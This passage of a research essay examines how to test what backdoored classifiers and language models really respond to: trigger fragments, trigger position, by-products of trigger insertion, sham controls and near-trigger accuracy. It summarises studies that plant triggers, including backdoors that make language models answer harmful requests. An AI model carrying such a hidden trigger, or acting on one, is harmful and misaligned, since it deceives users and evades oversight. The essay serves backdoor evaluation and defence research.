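2. Make poisoned examples, with all three words inserted and the label changed to the target, and contrast examples, with only two of the three words inserted and the label left alone. Each of the three possible pairs gets its own contrast examples.
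3. Continue training on these examples, but change only the model's internal representations of the three words.

The contrast examples must include reviews from the target class as well as from the others. If every review containing "friends" and "cinema" were labeled negative, for instance, that pair would become the trigger of a new backdoor that makes the model classify reviews as negative.

The table compares SOS with ordinary training on the whole sentence. Twitter and Jigsaw are collections of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or harmless.

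| Dataset | ASR, ordinary (%) | FTR, ordinary (%) | ASR, SOS (%) | FTR, SOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.97 | 63.85 | 95.66 | 8.35 |
| Amazon | 99.50 | 55.23 | 99.98 | 4.11 |
| Yelp | 98.54 | 72.02 | 97.18 | 5.50 |
| Twitter | 99.98 | 88.00 | 99.97 | 8.89 |
| Jigsaw | 99.49 | 99.23 | 98.50 | 10.27 |

The attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed, while the false triggered rate (FTR) fell to roughly the level of a model without a backdoor, at least on IMDB, where the unpoisoned rates are available.

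SOS also narrowed the trigger to the chosen words. Three other sentences containing "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" scored between 95.70 and 95.80 percent. The other eleven words of the original sentence made no measurable difference, so an explanation that highlighted the whole sentence would be wrong for this model.

An experiment by Sagar and colleagues indirectly tests whether an SOS model needs all its trigger words. They trained a model on the Jigsaw comments and altered a random 30 percent of the content words in each test input. If the trigger has three words, as in the main SOS experiments, all three stay intact about 0.7³ = 34 percent of the time, and at least one stays intact 97 percent of the time. The ASR fell from 99.18 percent to 34.05 percent when they deleted a letter from each chosen word, and to 34.76 percent when BERT supplied replacements. Both results are close to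 the 34 percent expected if the model needs all three words, and far below the 97 percent expected if any one is enough. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the ASR further, to between 22 and 27 percent, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the contrast examples. The SOS models also learned from scattered words instead of a complete sentence, and the backdoor training changed far fewer of their internal values. Yang and colleagues don't report a version with these two changes but no contrast examples. Their test phrases for IMDB leave out the pair "cinema" and "weekend", although the training covered it.

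### Partial patches in images

Raghuram and colleagues note that partial triggers tend to work well on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues have some evidence for this. They took eight kinds of trigger that cover the whole image, used their mask search to cut each one down to about 40 percent of the image, and trained new models on the reduced versions. The backdoors worked about as well as before, but the researchers tested them with the full triggers. The experiment therefore shows that training on part of a pattern is enough to create a backdoor that the whole pattern sets off, but not that the part would set off a model trained on the whole.

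Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, tested how contrast examples change a model's tolerance for altered patches. They planted a random 6 × 6 pixel block in small photographs from CIFAR-10. For the contrast examples, they hid a random 20 percent of the block and kept the correct label. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100 percent without contrast examples and 99.98 percent with them.

To measure tolerance, they had a program search for the largest change to the block that still set off the backdoor. Their score, called exclusivity, is

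Exclusivity = 1 − (largest change that still works / largest change possible)ᵏ

where the power k grows with the size of the block and the range of its pixel values. Exclusivity rose from 0 percent without contrast examples to 84.55 percent with them. It also rose steadily as the researchers hid less of the block in the contrast examples, making them more like the real trigger. This is a cleaner comparison than the one for SOS, because hiding the whole block turns the contrast examples into clean images and the method into ordinary backdoor training.

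Exclusivity doesn't measure the ASR of a partial patch, though, and the power k exaggerates the improvement. The largest change that still worked, measured as a distance between pixel values, fell only from 7.76 to 6.68, or about 14 percent. A deliberate search could still find some very large changes that the model with contrast examples tolerated.

The ordinary model's score of 0 percent is more revealing. By the definition of exclusivity, it means the search could push every pixel in the block to the opposite end of its range, turning light pixels dark and dark pixels light, and the model would still give the target label. The model therefore can't be relying on the trigger's particular arrangement of light and dark pixels.

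## Does the model respond to the trigger or to where it appears?

If a classifier still gives the target label after the light pixels in its trigger are made dark and the dark ones light, it may be responding to the trigger's location. Experimenters often stamp the pattern in the same place every time, as Gu and colleagues did with their digits, so the location predicts the target label as well as the pattern does.

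### Crossing the pattern with the position

To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of its position, the experimenter tests the planted pattern and a different pattern, each at the trained position and at another position. In the table, "yes" means the backdoor fires.

| What the model responds to | Planted pattern, trained position | Planted pattern, elsewhere | Different pattern, trained position | Different pattern, elsewhere |
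|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern, wherever it is | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anything added at that position | yes | no | yes | no |
| The pattern, but only at that position | yes | no | no | no |
| Either the pattern or the position | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Any added patch | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary ASR test covers only the first column, where every row has the same entry. The most common further test is to move the planted pattern. If the ASR then falls, the model may need both the pattern and the trained position, or it may accept anything at the trained position. Only testing a different pattern at the trained position can distinguish these two cases.

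If the planted pattern is a white cross and the substitute is a white circle, a "yes" in the third column could mean that the model accepts any pattern in that position or only white ones. Several substitutes, some as bright as the original and some not, are better than one. Testing several positions is also useful, because the effect of moving a trigger may depend on how far it moves.

### Moving a trigger by a few pixels

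In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) moved a trigger around an image and measured the ASR at each position. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide. The trigger was a 3 × 3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. The ASR was 100 percent at the trained position and fell below 50 percent when they moved the square by two or three pixels.

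The researchers then left the square in place and changed the brightness of its grey pixels from the original 128 (on a scale from 0 to 255). The ASR fell sharply when the pixels were darker but didn't change when they were brighter. The square therefore worked as a trigger as long as it was at least about as bright as the original.

These results show that the network's response to the pattern depends on where it appears, but not that the network recognises the pattern itself, because the researchers changed the pattern's brightness and not the arrangement of its pixels. A different bright mark in the same corner might have worked just as well.

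Flipping the whole image from left to right had an even larger effect. With a black and white version of the square, it cut the ASR of the VGG-19 network from 100 to 1.1 percent. A flip also reverses the pattern and the rest of the picture, so the change in position might not be the only cause. Reversing the rest of the picture seems to have little effect on the ASR, though. Another backdoor in the same study used a symmetrical trigger that looks the same after a flip, and its ASR was 95.6 percent before the flip and 95.7 percent after.

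### How a convolutional network can encode position

The trigger's position matters, which may seem odd because a convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image. A filter that detects a grey square should therefore detect it anywhere. Many networks then average each filter's responses over the image, which should remove any remaining information about position.

The borders give the position away. A filter centred on an edge pixel needs neighbours outside the image, and networks usually supply zeros for them, a practice called zero padding. Consider a row of five pixels, all with the value 1, and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours:

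Input: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

After one layer: 2, 3, 3, 3, 2

After two layers: 5, 8, 9, 8, 5

The input is the same everywhere, but after one layer the values at the ends differ from those in the middle, and after two layers the difference has spread inward. Because of these differences, later filters can respond to a pattern differently depending on how far it is from the border.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that zero padding leads networks to encode position and that networks without padding don't encode it. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), a VGG network trained without padding did much worse at finding the most noticeable object in a picture and at labelling every pixel, both of which depend on position. The final averaging doesn't remove position information. According to *Global Pooling, More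 than Meets the Eye* (2021), networks encode position in their separate channels (the outputs of different filters), and averaging within each channel preserves the differences between channels.

A trigger in the corner is next to the padding, and moving it by two or three pixels puts ordinary image content between it and the padding. The networks in Li and colleagues' experiment might therefore have learned to respond to a bright mark against the border. Repeating the experiment without padding would test this explanation.

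### Cropping, flipping and training on moved triggers

Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of their images. These changes move the trigger around only if it is added before them. Li and colleagues cropped the images first and stamped the trigger on afterwards, so it was in the same place in every poisoned example.

Stamping the trigger before cropping would vary its position, but the crop could remove some or all of it. The usual crop for these small photographs adds four pixels of padding on every side and cuts out a random 32 × 32 window, which has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions. If a 3 × 3 trigger is in the corner, 25 of these windows contain all of it, 24 contain part of it, and 32 contain none of it. About 40 percent of the poisoned examples would have the target label but no trigger, and another 30 percent would train the network to respond to a fragment.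 Placing the trigger at least four pixels from each edge avoids both problems.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved the trigger during training by randomly flipping the stamped images, shrinking them by up to four pixels, and filling the space around them with black. The table gives the VGG-19 network's ASR with and without these changes.

| Change to the test image | Trained on a fixed trigger (%) | Trained on transformed triggers (%) |
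|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Flipped | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and padded | 22.7 | 100.0 |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The researchers transformed the clean training images as well, since the black edges could otherwise have become a trigger themselves.

Training on transformed triggers completely prevented the drop in ASR, but only within the range covered in training. When the researchers shrank the test images by more than four pixels, the ASR again dropped steeply. The network had learned to tolerate certain changes rather than to recognise the trigger everywhere, so a test of position should include places where the trigger never appeared in training.

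For ordinary stamped images, the paper's saliency maps highlight the trigger in both kinds of network. After the researchers shrank and padded the images, the maps for the network trained on a fixed trigger mainly highlighted the object in the picture, while those for the other network still highlighted the trigger. Someone who checked only the maps for ordinary stamped images would have no reason to suspect that one network stops responding when the trigger moves by a few pixels.

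### Words in the wrong part of a prompt

A text prompt often has separate parts. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used prompts with an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", followed by the sentence itself as the input. They wanted a model to label a message "joy" only if the word "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" appeared in the input. Each word could be anywhere within its part.

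They trained LLaMA-7B in three ways. The first used no contrast examples. The second added contrast examples with one word in its correct part and the other word missing. The third also added examples with both words in the instruction, both in the input, or the two words swapped. The table shows how often each model answered "joy" when the poisoned examples made up 10 percent of the original training set. All rows except the first show false trigger rates.

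| Words in the test prompt | No contrast examples (%) | One-word contrast examples (%) | One-word and misplaced contrast examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, each in its correct part | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.93 |
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| "instantly" in the input | 2.06 | 2.33 | 1.15 |
| "frankly" in the input | 99.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 |
| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.83 | 3.04 | 1.42 |
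| Both in the instruction | 95.22 | 44.25 | 1.42 |
| Both in the input | 100.00 | 22.62 | 1.74 |
| Both, each in the other's part | 93.95 | 3.01 | 1.23 |

Without contrast examples, the model responded to "frankly" almost regardless of where it was, and "instantly" had no visible effect. The model had learned a one-word trigger that worked in either part of the prompt, but the planted trigger was two words in two particular parts.

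Contrast examples containing only one trigger word taught the model to require both words, but it still often responded when both were in the same part. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to the position of the trigger words. But the model almost never responded when the words were swapped, and its training data contained no swapped examples.

Word order might explain this. The instruction comes before the input, so "instantly" came before "frankly" in every poisoned example. Swapping the words always reverses that order, and putting both at random places in one part should reverse it about half the time. A model that required "instantly" and then "frankly", anywhere in the prompt, would respond to about half of the prompts with both words in one part and to none of the swapped ones. The rates at 3 percent poisoning were close to this prediction, at 54.21 and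 46.14 percent with both words in one part and 9.09 percent with the words swapped. The rates at 10 percent poisoning fit less well. Splitting the existing results by word order would show whether this explanation is correct.

### Too little poison, and a dip when there is more

The third kind of training worked well with enough poisoned examples but less consistently with few. At 1 percent poisoning, GPT-J-6B had an ASR of 81.50 percent, and the single trigger word "instantly" in the instruction activated the backdoor 32.94 percent of the time. At 3 percent, the ASR rose to 96.17 percent and the false trigger rate fell to 3.44 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very few poisoned examples over-learns the link between the trigger words and the target label, so part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

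For BLOOM-7B, raising the poisoning rate from 3 to 5 percent lowered the ASR from 94.47 to 76.70 percent, while the false trigger rates fell from about 2 to about 1 percent. The researchers attribute the lower ASR to the model over-learning the contrast examples and treating the trigger words as a sign to behave normally. There were five kinds of contrast example, each as numerous as the poisoned examples, so most of the training prompts containing these words had normal answers.

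Another experiment gives some support to the explanation for GPT-J-6B. With the poisoning fixed at 3 percent, halving the number of contrast examples raised the false trigger rate for "instantly" from 3.44 to 35.11 percent. The explanation for BLOOM-7B is weaker, because the ratio of contrast examples to poisoned ones was five to one at every level of poisoning, and the ASR was back at 99.67 percent at 10 percent poisoning. LLaMA-30B's ASR dipped even further, from 96.53 to 50.27 percent, before rising to 100 percent. The researchers averaged three evaluations for each result but don't report training each model several times, so chance differences between training runs could also be responsible.

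### Later position tests on language models

Newer experiments give mixed results, partly because they test different kinds of position. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2-3B on the trigger "James Bond" and then put other words between the two names. The ASR fell from 86.76 percent to 74.28 percent with one word in between, 50.00 percent with two, and 43.72 percent with twenty. "James" alone produced an ASR of 42.73 percent, so with twenty words in between, the second name added almost nothing. Reversing the names also lowered the ASR considerably. But when the researchers trained the model on several similar two-word triggers together, putting twenty words in between hardly changed the ASR, which was 86.43 percent.

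Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, placing the whole trigger at the start, middle or end of the request. Position made little difference for some of the backdoors but mattered for others, although they conclude that its effect is minimal. With the trigger "Current year: 2024", Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 66, 66 and 64 percent at the three positions. With "Discussing OpenAI", the same model answered 33 of 50 requests when the trigger was at the start and 9 of 50 when it was at the end, a gap much too large to be chance. Qwen2.5-7B's count also fell, but by less, from 19 to 9.

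Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme case in *Forgetting to Forget*, where a model was far more sensitive to the trigger's position than to its exact wording. They trained the model to stop reproducing the Harry Potter books unless a prompt began with "current year: 2025". The model scored 90.71 for word-for-word reproduction when the trigger was at the very start of the prompt, but only 1.41 when three unrelated tokens came before it. Changing the trigger to "current yr: 2025" left the score at 89.28.

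Shang and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to give the first few tokens a large share of their attention. They argue that it comes from training a model to forget and is not a general property of backdoors. As evidence, they trained ordinary backdoors with the trigger at the start, middle or end, and on three of four tasks the ASR was at least 98 percent for every position. But they trained a separate model for each position, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a trigger in any of these places but doesn't test whether it still responds after the trigger moves.

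A model can learn to respond to position without any trigger words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B to label news articles "World" whenever the input was at least 90 tokens long. They then took articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers that the model receives along with the words. Adding 40 or 80 to every number left the rate of "World" answers unchanged at 24.2 percent. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised the rate to 81.7 percent, and tripling them raised it to 100 percent. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens rather than their absolute positions.

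This technique could also help explain the Harry Potter result. Putting tokens in front of the trigger changes both its distance from the start and the words that come before it. Changing only the position numbers would separate the effect of position from the effect of the preceding words.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to activate its backdoor only when an input started with the string "cf" and reached a minimum length. The training data included contrast examples that met only one condition, but the model still began to respond to "cf" in inputs that were too short. Adding more contrast examples just below the required length largely corrected this. Contrast examples for position may therefore need to be close to the trained position, because a model can fit distant ones with a much looser rule.

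## Did the model learn a by-product of inserting the trigger?

Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their pasted pictures because a network might have learned to detect the borders instead of the pictures. Some triggers require a program to warp the whole image or rewrite the whole sentence, and a model might learn to detect the program's side effects instead of the intended trigger.

### A warp and its traces

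The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight warp that is the same for every image. A warping field M gives each pixel of the warped image an offset to the point in the original image that supplies its colour. To make M, the researchers laid a 4 × 4 grid of control points over the image, gave each point a random offset averaging half a pixel horizontally and half a pixel vertically, and interpolated smoothly between the points.

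Most offsets therefore point between pixels, and the program has to blend the nearest ones. Suppose a row of pixels contains one bright line and the program samples it half a pixel to the side:

Before: 0, 0, 100, 0, 0

After: 0, 50, 50, 0

The line is now twice as wide and half as bright. It looks the same whether it was shifted left or right, so we can tell from the softening that a program resampled the image, but not how the program bent it.

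After ordinary backdoor training, the networks had high clean accuracy and ASR, but Nguyen and Tran concluded that the networks had learned "pixel-wise artifacts" rather than the warp. They don't say which artifacts, but softening of this kind is an obvious candidate.

### Scattered points as evidence

Their evidence comes from trigger inversion, which searches a trained network for a small pattern that produces a chosen label when added to ordinary images. For the label "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the search found a large pattern shaped like an airplane in an unpoisoned network, but only a few scattered points in the ordinarily trained backdoored network. Results were similar for handwritten digits and traffic signs. For photographs of faces, the patterns were too sparse to interpret, even in unpoisoned networks.

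A few dots don't bend the image, so a network that responds to them doesn't need the warp. But the search could only return added pixels, and it would have returned some pattern of them even if the network had learned the warp exactly. The dots also look nothing like softened edges. They show that the network is vulnerable to small pixel changes, but concluding that this vulnerability makes it respond to warped images requires a further inference.

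A direct test would be to run the same network on images warped by a different field. If it had learned only resampling traces, it would still classify these images as "airplane". Nguyen and Tran don't report this result for the ordinarily trained networks.

### Training on perturbed warps

They did use other warping fields to repair the training. Each training image had a 0.1 probability of receiving the planted warp and the target label, and a 0.2 probability of receiving a perturbed version of the warp and keeping its true label. The other images were unchanged. The perturbed images are contrast examples for the editing process because they have been resampled too, so resampling alone no longer predicts the target label.

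| Dataset | Clean images, true label (%) | Planted warp, target label (%) | Perturbed warp, true label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| Traffic signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| Faces | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

On CIFAR-10, only 6.45 percent of the perturbed images received a wrong label, so the perturbed warp could have set off the backdoor in at most about 7 percent of the images from other classes. Eight networks, each trained with a different planted field, had nearly the same accuracies. The scattered points also disappeared, and trigger inversion returned patterns like those from an unpoisoned network. This fits the researchers' explanation, although training on any slightly distorted images with true labels might make a network less sensitive to dots.

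The repaired networks clearly don't respond to every resampled image, but it is less clear that they recognise the planted warp in particular. The perturbed field adds a separate random offset of up to one pixel in each direction to every pixel, so neighbouring pixels scatter and edges become ragged. In a triggered image, neighbouring pixels move almost together. A network could therefore tell the two apart by responding to any smooth warp.

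A small experiment supports the view that the repaired network uses the bending itself. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98 percent of the clean ones correctly and gave the target label to 96 percent of the triggered ones. Photographing a screen resamples the picture again, which should blur or replace faint traces of the first resampling but preserve the bend.

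### Grammar as a trigger

In a close parallel for text, *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing program called SCPN rewrote each poisoned sentence as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The method is still in use, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

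A model trained on such sentences might respond to the structure, the opening conjunction, the comma, or the dropped words and plainer phrasing that SCPN tends to produce. In one published example, SCPN changed "definitely an improvement" to "an improvement" and "so deadly seriously" to "seriously".

Qi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate paraphrased sentences from untouched ones using their models' internal features, as a measure of how well the models had learned syntax. With BERT's features, the classifier was right 96.58 percent of the time. But the two groups differed in other patterns left by the paraphrasing program as well as in syntax, so the score doesn't isolate syntax.

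Another of their experiments shows that the program's other traces can be enough for a model to use. They repeated the attack with more common structures, including a noun phrase followed by a full stop, which 17.2 percent of the ordinary training reviews already had. With that structure, the ASR was 94.23 percent. If the model had responded to the structure alone, and half of the ordinary reviews with it were negative, it would have misclassified about 0.172 × 0.5 × 0.94 = 8 percent of all clean reviews as positive. Clean accuracy would then have been six or seven points lower than with the rare structure, but it was only 0.63 points lower, at 89.72 percent. The model must therefore have been distinguishing paraphrased reviews from natural ones with the same structure.

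When the trigger is a rare structure, the program's habits seem to matter much less. To test a possible defence, Qi and colleagues had SCPN rewrite every test review in a very common structure. For clean reviews, this adds the program's habits without the trigger. The backdoored BERT classified 79.28 percent of the rewritten clean reviews correctly, and an unpoisoned BERT 82.02 percent. If the habits alone had set off the backdoor, nearly every negative review would have been classified as positive, and accuracy would have been close to 50 percent. Because the figures average over both classes, they rule out a wholesale shift towards "positive" but not a modest one.

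The two results are compatible. A rare opening clause is an easy cue, so a model that can use it gains little from fainter ones. When the structure is common, the model has to use other cues.

### The conjunction or the structure?

Among the published paraphrases, every one begins with "when", "as", "that", "because" or "if". He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, measured how well single words give away the poisoned examples. For each word they computed

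z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of training examples containing the word, p̂ is the share of those with a given label, and p is that label's share of the whole dataset. If a word occurs in 900 examples, 90 percent of them have the target label, and the label's overall share is 50 percent, then z = 0.4/0.0167 = 24. The researchers removed the examples containing words with extreme scores and counted which ones they had caught:

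| Dataset | Poisoned examples missed (%) | Clean examples removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.2 | 26.5 |
| Offensive language | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| News topics | 25.9 | 12.1 |

For offensive language and question answering, a rule about a few words fits the training data almost as well as the planted rule about grammar. It fits the film reviews less well because many clean examples contain the same words. These figures describe only the data, so a model may have learned a different rule.

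For news topics, filtering on extreme words and extreme grammatical features together left 7.2 percent of the poisoned examples. A model trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 99.5 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for an unpoisoned model. Some less conspicuous cue was therefore enough to plant the backdoor, though that cue could have been a conjunction whose score fell just below the cut-off.

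Shen and colleagues provide evidence against the simplest word rule, that "when" anywhere in a sentence is enough to trigger the backdoor. They shuffled the words of the training sentences, which keeps every conjunction but destroys the grammar. For film reviews, the difference in ASR between the poisoned and unpoisoned BERT fell from 72.72 to 22.00 points. Under that rule, shuffling should have had little effect. But shuffling also moves "when" away from the front, so the model might still have relied on the first word.

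Content words, at least, matter little to whether a syntactic trigger works. In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) replaced the common content words in each sentence with words that the model associated with another label, leaving function words, punctuation and rare words alone. They made ten random versions of each sentence and flagged it if the model confidently kept its original label in at least nine. In tests of five sentence structures on film reviews with BERT, this flagged between 94.3 and 99.4 percent of the poisoned sentences and about 7 to 14 percent of the clean ones. They also wrote some sentences with the trigger structures by hand, without a paraphrasing program. The model classified one of these, "Why you are suffering from such a pain?", as positive. A few chosen examples can't establish how often this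 happens, but they show that the backdoor can work without the quirks of the program's output.

Attention scores don't settle the question either. *SynGhost* (2024) reports that a backdoored BERT attends especially to an opening "when" and to punctuation, and interprets this as a sign that syntax drives the prediction. But a model that had learned only the word and the punctuation would show the same pattern.

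To distinguish between the explanations, one could test the model on sentences that have the conjunction but not the structure, such as "When did the jokes stop being funny?", and on sentences that have the structure but no conjunction, such as "Had you seen it, you would agree." None of these studies reports this comparison.

### Writing style

Style triggers are harder to separate from the program that makes them. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that uses the program STRAP to rewrite text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The trigger is therefore whatever STRAP produces, including its mistakes. Shen and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of the poetic test sentences were unlike the model's training data.

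A natural test is to compare the trigger style with another style produced by the same program, STRAP. If a model trained on biblical-style sentences responds equally to Shakespearean ones, it has probably learned to recognise STRAP's output. The test should use only sentences that an unpoisoned model still labels correctly. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with BERT, only about a fifth of the biblical-style film reviews would qualify.

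### Traces in the high frequencies

Some traces in an image are easier to see after converting it into a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe abrupt ones. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) examined eight kinds of trigger and found strong high frequencies in all of them. Some came from the pattern itself, such as the sharp edges of a small white square. Others came from the insertion method, such as blending two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

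Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on clean images and on images with random blocks, noise, shadows or blended pictures, but none of the triggers. It caught 98.5 percent of triggered images on average when it worked from the images' frequencies. Different triggers therefore leave similar traces, and for many of them a backdoored model could learn to respond to general signs of editing instead of the specific trigger. A detector that worked from the pixels of CIFAR-10 images did much worse, catching only 1.38 percent of those with a white square. The general traces may be harder to learn from pixels, which are an ordinary classifier's input.

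The same study planted smooth triggers. Ordinary patterns with their high frequencies filtered out had an average ASR of 75.54 percent, while a smooth pattern designed by optimisation reached 97.25 percent. High frequencies are therefore not necessary for a backdoor. But the researchers trained new networks on the smooth patterns, so the results don't show what a network trained on a sharp-edged trigger uses. An experimenter could train a network on the sharp-edged trigger, then test it on the trigger's low and high frequencies separately.

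*Don't FREAK Out* (2023) reports that networks are sensitive to different frequencies in clean and poisoned images. This difference could come from either the trigger's design or its insertion.

### Sham insertion

A sham insertion repeats the process of inserting a trigger but leaves out the trigger itself, just as a sham operation in medicine leaves out only the part that is supposed to work. The experimenter runs the original editing program on clean inputs, changes only the choice that defines the trigger, and measures how often the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For the French model, this means running the original script with three other words, so that the double space stays. For Qi and colleagues' trigger, it means paraphrasing with another sentence structure, as their defence happened to do.

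Testing the warp requires more than one sham because the network might have learned any of several rules. The table gives the label that each rule predicts for an image from outside the target class.

| Test image | Responds to the planted warp only | Responds to any smooth bending | Responds to any resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted field | target | target | target |
| New smooth field, made in the same way | true | target | target |
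| Whole image shifted by half a pixel | true | true | target |
| Planted field applied to a larger original, then shrunk | target | target | true |

The second and third rows are sham controls. A half-pixel shift softens the image without bending it. The last row adds the bend but removes most of the usual traces, because the experimenter bends the original at full size and then shrinks it. If the original is eight times as wide as the final image, the experimenter multiplies the offsets by eight, and softening about one pixel wide shrinks to an eighth of a pixel. The traffic signs suit this test because some of the originals are up to 250 pixels wide and the clean training images were also shrunk.

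Suppose an ordinarily trained network gives the target label to 99 percent of images with the planted field, 96 percent with a new field and 94 percent with the half-pixel shift, while an unpoisoned network gives it to 1 percent in each case. Resampling alone then accounts for nearly all of the ASR, and Nguyen and Tran's diagnosis is right. If the rates are instead 99, 96 and 2 percent, the network responds to smooth bending in general rather than specifically to the planted field. The perturbed images in *WaNet* can't reveal this second fault, because their fields aren't smooth.

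A sham that fails to set off the backdoor shows that the by-product alone isn't enough, but the network may still need it together with the intended trigger. The last row tests whether it does. If the ASR falls when the bend lacks its usual traces, the network was using both.

When a sham sets off the backdoor, the experimenter can add sham examples with their true labels to the training data and train again. The experimenter should then test the new model on shams it hasn't seen, such as new smooth fields, because it may have learned to ignore only the kind in its training data.

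For some backdoors, the experimenter must first decide what counts as the trigger. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), a neural network hides a string of text in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) uses the same technique and describes the key to the backdoor as the network and the string together. A sham control uses the same network to hide a different string. If the classifier responds as often as it does to the original string, the string is irrelevant and the classifier has learned to respond to the noise the network adds to every image.

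## Which other inputs set off the backdoor?

A sham control tests only whether traces of the trigger's insertion set off the backdoor. To find other inputs that do, experimenters can write near misses, which resemble the trigger but shouldn't work, or have a program search for patterns that do work. Near misses are easy to interpret but only test rules that somebody has thought of. A search can also find unexpected rules, but some of the patterns it finds may be unrelated to the backdoor.

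### Near-trigger accuracy

In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues gave models a similar-looking but different trigger and counted how often the output stayed in the original language. They call this share near-trigger accuracy (NTA):

NTA = (inputs with a near trigger on which the model behaves normally) / (all inputs with a near trigger)

The planted trigger was three Latin-looking words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The researchers took partly trained versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and continued training them with poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had the trigger at a random position, followed by 300 tokens of text translated into German. Because the position was random, the model could not rely on where the trigger appeared.

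When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean documents, neither NTA nor clean accuracy fell. When they used ten fully poisoned batches, NTA fell somewhat but clean accuracy did not. The models had begun to respond to near triggers, which a test on ordinary text did not detect. When the researchers trained a model on five poisoned batches and then on clean text, NTA quickly returned to nearly 100 percent, while the attack success rate (ASR) declined slowly.

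That recovery could happen without the model learning a more exact rule. Suppose the model switches to German when an internal score exceeds 2, and the planted trigger scores 6 while a near trigger scores 3. If clean training halves both scores, the planted trigger still works at 3, but the near trigger fails at 1.5. NTA rises, although the model still responds to the same features, only more weakly.

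Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the same three words followed them. NTA stayed high across these models, but the paper gives exact figures for only one, which was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that had the planted trigger, 7 percent of those with a near trigger and none of those without a trigger, so its NTA was 93 percent. The model was fairly selective even though its training data, which included refusals of requests without a trigger, had no contrast examples with altered triggers.

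### What a high score covers

The paper and its appendices give the planted trigger but not the near triggers, so it is hard to say what the model was selective about. If a near trigger was three other Latin-looking words, a high NTA is evidence that the model doesn't respond to every Latin-looking phrase. But a model that responded to "Harmoniastra" alone would also score 100 percent. If the near trigger kept "Harmoniastra" and changed the other two words, that model would score zero, and one that responded to "Servius" alone would score 100 percent.

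NTA is an average, so, as with trigger fragments, it can hide differences between near triggers. An NTA of 93 percent could mean that every near trigger sets off the backdoor 7 percent of the time, or that one near trigger in fourteen does so every time.

As with the ASR, testing more prompts makes the NTA more precise, but the result still covers only the kinds of near miss that were tested. For a trigger made of words, a reasonable set would include fragments, reorderings, misspellings, synonyms and unrelated phrases of the same kind, with a separate NTA for each.

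### Triggers defined by meaning

Some backdoors respond to a subject rather than a string. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, distinguish triggers that consist of specific tokens from those that depend on the input's meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. Unlike a planted string, a subject has no exact boundary, so the experimenter must first decide which prompts belong to it and then test which prompts activate the backdoor.

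Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one such trigger. The first was trained to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything related to fruit. The second had a fixed reply for prompts about both fruit and snow sports, and the third for prompts that combined astrology with prophetic-sounding language. On 100 new prompts of each kind, the fruit model gave its reply to 91 percent of the fruit prompts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The corresponding rates were 96 and 1 percent for the fruit and snow sports model, and 91 and 0 percent for the astrology model.

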